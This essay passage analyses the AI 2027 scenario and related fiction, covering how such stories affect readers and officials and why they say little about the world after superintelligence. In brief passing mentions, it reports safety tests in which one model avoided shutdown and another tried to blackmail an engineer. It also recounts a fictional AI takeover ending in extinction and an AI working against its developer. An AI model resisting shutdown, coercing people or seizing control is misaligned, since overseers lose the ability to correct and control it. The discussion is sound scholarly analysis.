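Detail also gives critics something specific to dispute. Scott Alexander hoped that the scenario would be specific enough for people to say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own. Lunt quotes this remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He thought the forecast was far off, and published his own predictions because being right in 2027 would count only if he had put them on record. Because the scenario specifies how the AI kills people, Vitalik Buterin could object that it neglects defences against engineered disease. A bare statement that AI might cause extinction would have given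 him much less to dispute.

### Climate stories, one month later

Experiments on probability show how a story can distort an estimate, but not whether reading one changes attitudes for long. Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) tested this with climate fiction in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, which they describe as the first experiment of its kind. They measured beliefs soon after readers finished a short story and again a month later.

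Colby News' *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?* describes an experiment in which researchers recruited more than 2,000 Americans and divided them into three groups. One group read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", in which a sceptical businessman and a climate scientist discuss global warming. Another read Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", which is set in a grim future. The researchers chose people whom an earlier classification had labelled "Concerned" or "Cautious" about global warming, so the results don't show how the stories would affect people who reject climate science.

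At first, both stories made readers more worried about global warming and more likely to expect it to harm them personally, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction*. The effect came partly from how absorbed readers felt in the story and, for some beliefs, from how closely they identified with the characters. Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction* describes the increase in concern as small. After a month, the researchers could no longer statistically distinguish any remaining effect from chance.

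The researchers expected novels to have stronger and longer-lasting effects than short stories, but this experiment didn't test novels. In a later article, Schneider-Mayerson argued that because the effects fade, people need a steady supply of climate stories in different forms (summarised in Empirical Ecocriticism's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*).

Neither story is a dated account of a transition, so the experiment can only suggest how *AI 2027* might affect its readers. The scenario is much longer, and its authors present it as a forecast, which could make readers take it more seriously or argue with it more. How much the fading matters depends on the reader. An official drafting a rule that week may act before the effect fades, while a voter may have to wait two years for an election.

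Frightening readers can also backfire. In an earlier survey of climate fiction readers, *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, Schneider-Mayerson (2018) found that many associated climate change with intensely negative emotions. He thought these emotions could discourage them from getting involved, and that awareness was of little use unless people also heard about effective ways to act. On that view, the race ending could alarm readers without helping them act, whereas *AI 2040: Plan A* at least gives them a policy to support or oppose.

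### Ten million views

The *AI 2027* website had nearly a million visitors by late July 2025, according to Canducci. That month, the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a video about the scenario. The charity wrote in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it was time for the wider public to join the conversation. The video's makers had expected no more than 50,000 views, but Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* that it had passed 10 million by March 2026.

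The average view lasted about ten minutes, or 29 percent of the video. The makers admitted that they had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed anyone's behaviour. The survey that the scenario's authors use had shown no rise in public attention to AI by August 2026.

Press coverage makes the effect of the scenario even harder to isolate. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* discussed it alongside safety tests in which one AI model avoided being shut down and another tried to blackmail an engineer. A reader who came away more worried about AI could have been reacting to the tests rather than the scenario.

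### A reader in the White House

The scenario's best-known reader is the US vice president, J. D. Vance. In May 2025 he told Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, that he had read it. He treated a pause in AI development as conceivable if the technology escaped human control, but worried that pausing would hurt the United States in its race with China.

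Few forecasts by small nonprofits reach a vice president, and Vance did not simply dismiss the idea of a pause. But his worry about China is the same argument the fictional president accepts in the race ending, with disastrous results. Vance may have read the story as a warning about losing the race as much as about taking part in it. The interview also doesn't show what he believed beforehand, so nobody can tell how much the scenario changed his mind.

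It had no visible effect on Vance's public position a year later. In May 2026 a reporter asked him whether the government should require a review of new AI models. He answered that President Trump "wants us to be pro-innovation" and to win the AI race, according to the Catholic newspaper The Dialog. That September he told a Christian podcaster that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted his unease with the administration's support for deregulation and new data centres.

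Vance could have found the scenario convincing and still supported that policy. Sarma and colleagues at RAND point out that two people who accept the same forecast may act differently because they have different goals, constraints and attitudes to risk. They add that officials have often made little use of forecasts, partly because officials can't tell from a probability whether a particular decision would change it. *AI 2027* does connect a decision, the committee's vote, to an outcome, but it gives officials only two fictional outcomes to compare.

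Marcus fears that such stories make the race worse. He thinks they help AI companies raise money by making superintelligence seem close, and give people in both the United States and China who favour confrontation a reason to demand more speed. Vance's answer fits the second claim, but competition with China had shaped American technology policy for years before the scenario appeared. The fall in share prices after CitriniResearch's memo suggests that investors do sometimes react to a story, but Marcus doesn't identify any investment that *AI 2027* encouraged. To test his argument, a researcher would have to ask investors and officials about their expectations and plans before they read the scenario and again several months later.

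## Why so little is said about the world afterwards

*AI 2027* describes the theft of an AI model server by server but gives only a few paragraphs to the world that the struggle leads to. Most other stories about the transition are similarly brief about what follows it. Critics and authors have suggested at least five explanations, and counting the text helps show which works each one fits.

### How much of each work comes after the transition

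The table's strict count includes only text set after the story's last upheaval. The generous count starts earlier, when the new order is mostly in place but people are still adjusting to it. The figures for *Accelerando* are shares of its pages, and those for *Manna* and *AI 2027* are shares of the text, including any explanatory boxes. The figures for the last two works are rough estimates.

| Work | Strict count | Generous count | Where the generous count starts |
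|---|---|---|---|
| *Manna* | Nearly 60% | Over 60% | Jacob's life in the American dormitory |
| *Accelerando* | 9% | 38% | The third part, "Singularity" |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 3% | 5% | The start of 2029 |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 0.9% | 1.8% | Early 2030 |
| *AI 2040: Plan A*, main story | Close to 0% | Close to 0% | The handover to AI in 2040 |
| *The Ministry for the Future* | 0% | Perhaps 5–10% | The 58th climate conference |

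The last section of the race ending, "2030: Takeover", takes up about 2,200 of the page's 121,000 characters, and half of them cover the extinction and the months before it. In the slowdown ending, most of the 3 percent is about who might end up in power. Only about 380 characters describe the settled world.

Marshall Brain's *Manna* is the exception. It describes his good society at length and barely explains how anyone founded it, so an author can write a full end state if he leaves out the path to it. The description is still selective. The last chapter explains how Australians test an idea for a restaurant. The robots simulate it, ask 1,000 people whether they are interested, and open one branch if anybody is. But government and voting appear only as two of the seventeen subjects listed for Jacob's orientation.

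### Prediction fails beyond superintelligence

Vinge's wall is the most obvious explanation, but it doesn't seem sufficient. Nobody can say what minds much greater than ours would build, which fits the race ending, where an AI makes every important decision. But AI Futures Project lost confidence in its forecast long before that point in the story, and about four-fifths of the race version still covers 2027 and later. Since the team was willing to write three years of events it could hardly predict, it could have written a fourth.

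*The Ministry for the Future* is harder to explain this way, because it has no superintelligence and its end state is just as thin. Superintelligence also puts less of the future beyond an author's reach than this explanation suggests. In the slowdown ending, superhuman AIs reflect on the meaning of existence, and no human author could report their conclusions. But whether citizens can vote out the people who control those AIs is a question about human institutions, and an author can simply choose the answer.

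### Happiness makes a poor plot

George Orwell argued in "Can Socialists Be Happy?", an essay published under a pseudonym at Christmas 1943, that writers had always failed to describe permanent happiness. He said that preachers could terrify people with hell but described heaven only vaguely, and that the Christmas dinner of Dickens's poor Cratchit family convinces readers because it comes only once a year. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache, who thinks happiness consists of not having toothache.

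Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, observed in "Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly" (2021) that utopias tend to sound dull, because nobody in them has a serious problem, and uniform, because an author can describe only a few ways of living. They also sound alien, because people are uneasy about a life very different from their own. Almost everyone likes freedom and plenty in the abstract, but a detailed description of one person's ideal day appeals to fewer people.

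The last chapter of *Manna* illustrates many of these difficulties, though they did not stop Brain from writing it. Jacob has no conflict with anyone, and much of the chapter lists things people enjoy. Brain avoids uniformity by giving residents very different lives, but one of these lives involves keeping a brain on a rack, which Jacob finds "creepy".

Charles Stross gets around the difficulty in *Accelerando* by setting a family quarrel in the settled world of the last chapter. Aineko, the superintelligent cat, arrives with a message that claims to come from a lost copy of Manfred. To find out whether the message is safe, the cat wants to run another copy of Manfred alongside it and then destroy both. In return it offers him Pamela, his former wife, and says it drove the couple apart because "A contented Manfred is an idle Manfred". A child with a blade for a third arm then kills the cat's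 body. Readers also learn about everyday life during the quarrel, including that children may kill one another in games because their families can restore them from backups.

Stross therefore writes 26 pages about an end state that isn't happy. This explanation fits the forecasts less well. If hell is easier to describe than heaven, the race ending should have a long description of the world after the takeover, but it has the shortest of any ending in *AI 2027*. That may be because no people are left to suffer in it. In the slowdown ending, ten to twenty ambitious people share control of a superintelligence, which offers plenty of conflict, but *AI 2027* has no scenes about it.

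### Imagination stays in the present

The American critic Fredric Jameson argued in "Progress versus Utopia" (1982) that science fiction lets readers see their own time as the past of something still to come, rather than really giving them pictures of the future. He thought attempts to imagine utopia were most revealing where they failed, because the failures show what people's own society prevents them from imagining.

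Brain's Australia has several such places. It has abolished ownership, profit and advertising, but newcomers choose their lives from a printed catalogue of over 3,000 pages, with every item priced in credits. It reminds Jacob of an old Sears catalogue. He could live almost any way he likes, and he moves to an imitation of an eighteenth-century town.

*On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about more recent writing. Some people who expect superintelligence also expect that shares in AI companies will buy moons and galaxies. The essay attributes this to "a huge lack of imagination" and argues that today's property rights would probably not survive the arrival of superintelligence. It could be wrong, since property has outlasted many revolutions in technology, although none of them involved a superintelligence.

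Jameson's argument predicts the content of an ending better than its length. An author who can't imagine anything new can still fill four chapters with rearranged pieces of the present, as Brain did.

### Detail costs allies

The clearest evidence about any author's motives comes from the *AI 2040* team, which moved galaxy auctions out of its main story and into an epilogue and a supplement so as not to put off Washington. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main story leaves out superintelligences solving whatever philosophical problems can be solved and then, "in consultation with human governments", helping to plan humanity's future among the stars.

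The reaction to the epilogue suggests that this worry was justified. In the epilogue, people receive claims on distant resources and may sell them. The rich buy up other people's galaxies, so the distribution of wealth before superintelligence becomes permanent, though those at the bottom are still very rich by the standards of 2026. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (July 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that this inequality would be in lifespans rather than luxuries, because a person's supply of usable energy would eventually limit how long she could live. Someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

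Other readers disagreed about who should receive anything. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario didn't want to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists or other fanatics. Another answered that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than religious war, and that the obvious alternative was an unlimited struggle over whose values would win. A third asked what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful forever. This argument had nothing to do with the treaty between the United States and China that AI Futures Project most wants governments to adopt.

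A reader in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, suspected that much of the scenario was too "out there" to persuade politicians, even without the galaxies. Karl Widerquist's doubts about the Australian half of *Manna* are an earlier example of the same problem.

This explanation works less well for the other books. A novelist doesn't need readers to agree on a policy, and *AI 2027* would have lost no allies by describing a world without people. The explanation could apply to the slowdown ending, since describing the committee as either democrats or tyrants would have offended somebody, but that has not been given as the reason.

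### Leaving the choice to later people

Some writers think an author shouldn't try to settle the end state. The philosopher William MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society that is on course for an extremely good future, whatever that future turns out to be. Its members would still have to decide what to aim for, but they would be safe and well informed enough to decide sensibly. *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, applies a similar idea to space. It suggests delaying large-scale settlement and restricting grabs for resources, because whoever gets the resources first could dominate everyone else, and how people divide them could shape the future for a very long time.

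Robinson's view of utopia as a process fits this explanation well, and *AI 2040* fits it partly. In the July comments, a member of AI Futures Project wrote that in practice people should mostly leave the problems in the epilogue to sufficiently wise AIs. The team offered possible answers anyway because it wanted to be more concrete than "handoff to the AIs". He agreed that making AIs wise enough might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

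An author who leaves the choice to later generations can still describe the arrangements that will let them choose. *AI 2040* includes some of these. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, *AI 2040*'s supplement on space suggests that governments could distribute 10 percent of cosmic resources at first, another 10 percent after a century and another 10 percent after a millennium. If the first distribution went badly, people would have time to change the rules.

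The slowdown ending contains no such arrangement. It leaves open who will hold power, but a few committee members in the story can decide that for everyone else. Leaving the future blank can therefore look like respect for people's freedom to shape it, even when most people in the story have no say.

### Who rules after the slowdown

At the end of the slowdown, the Oversight Committee could still either give up its control of the AIs or keep it for good. AI 2027 says the committee can't put off the choice indefinitely, because people would eventually understand how much power it had and demand that power back. Some members might refuse because they had broken the law while rising to power and feared that a superintelligent investigator would find out.

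AI 2027 calls both outcomes plausible. It adds that the main struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, because the AIs could already foresee it, and that by 2030 every committee member would probably know whether he or she had a firm hold on power. The story itself covers 2028 almost month by month, with sections on a peace treaty and an election campaign, but leaves out this struggle, which is part of the transition rather than of the world afterwards.

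A reader can't judge the slowdown ending without knowing what the world afterwards is like. Suppose she rates extinction at 0 and a free, prosperous world at 100, and thinks the committee is as likely to keep its power as to give it up. If she rates permanent rule by the committee at 80, because life would be comfortable, the ending is worth 90 on average. If she rates it at 10, the ending is worth 55. If she rates it at −100, because she thinks permanent tyranny would be much worse than extinction, the ending is worth 0, no better than the race ending. The story contains very little to help her choose among these ratings.

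It does contain a few clues about daily life. Everyone has a superintelligent adviser on a smartphone, which tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government runs a surveillance system that mostly deals with real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations reduces dissent. Readers aren't told which topics are forbidden, though this would have taken only one more sentence, so they can't tell what kind of society this is. It might be a decent one if the topics are recipes for weapons, but if they include the committee, it is a dictatorship, although it provides good medical care.

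Questions about ownership can also reveal drawbacks that a short ending leaves out. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses how anyone would enforce a bargain between parties at distant stars. One party might keep its side for two million years before discovering that the other had cheated, and the news would take even longer to reach the cheat's other trading partners. The article develops a suggestion from *AI 2040*'s supplement that every probe people send out to settle space must carry a superintelligent watchman. Readers who like the idea of owning a galaxy may like it less once they know that secure ownership could require these watchmen.

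A lack of attractive detail can also make people give up on human control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone who was building AI at a large laboratory. He didn't want a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, but he saw no other option after superintelligence and preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, found such views common there and argues that even optimistic visions leave little room for people to govern themselves. Her evidence is anecdotal, but a person who has never read a convincing account of people governing themselves alongside superintelligence may easily conclude that it can't happen.

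### When a sparse ending is acceptable

Some decisions don't depend on what kind of society should come afterwards. A committee member who believes that Agent-4 is working against the company has a strong reason to stop using it, whatever she thinks about basic income or space settlement. Nearly every society that people might want requires them to stay alive and in control. An author trying to persuade officials to secure that first can reasonably leave the rest for later, especially since each added detail is likely to be wrong and gives somebody a reason to object.

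Good outcomes need more description than bad ones, because people have to choose among them and pay for them. Kaveh complained about how briefly forecasters describe extinction, but length matters less in that case, since a reader doesn't need to know what the AI builds on Earth in 2035 to decide that she would rather live.

Publishing a description of an end state can also do harm. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that if respected forecasters treat a permanent underclass as tolerable, politicians may come to accept one and forget the condition that even the poorest must be rich. People who expect their present wealth to fix their position permanently also have a reason to take reckless risks now and to oppose safety measures that might delay their profits. The epilogue would reserve 10 percent of resources for people who had behaved altruistically, but according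 to the post, this probably would not outweigh the incentive to grab as much as possible.

Yet the post itself proposes rules for dividing up space. Nobody would be able to sell their share, and the post points out that many Russians sold their vouchers for state companies cheaply after the Soviet Union fell, which left control with a few people. It also suggests allocating only the space within 1,000 light years at first, and deciding later how to allocate each shell beyond that. A commenter replied that people might win later rounds by cloning themselves, and the author suggested counting clones as one person. These are early ideas, and publishing them allowed other people to criticise and improve them.

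The longer people can wait to decide a question, the more safely an author can leave it out. Governments could agree to put off dividing distant galaxies for centuries, but the question of who controls the AIs can't wait, because *AI 2027* suggests that a committee that seized control could probably keep it indefinitely. Readers would learn more about the downsides of the slowdown from a scene in 2028 in which one committee member decides whether to go to Congress than from another page about the solar system.
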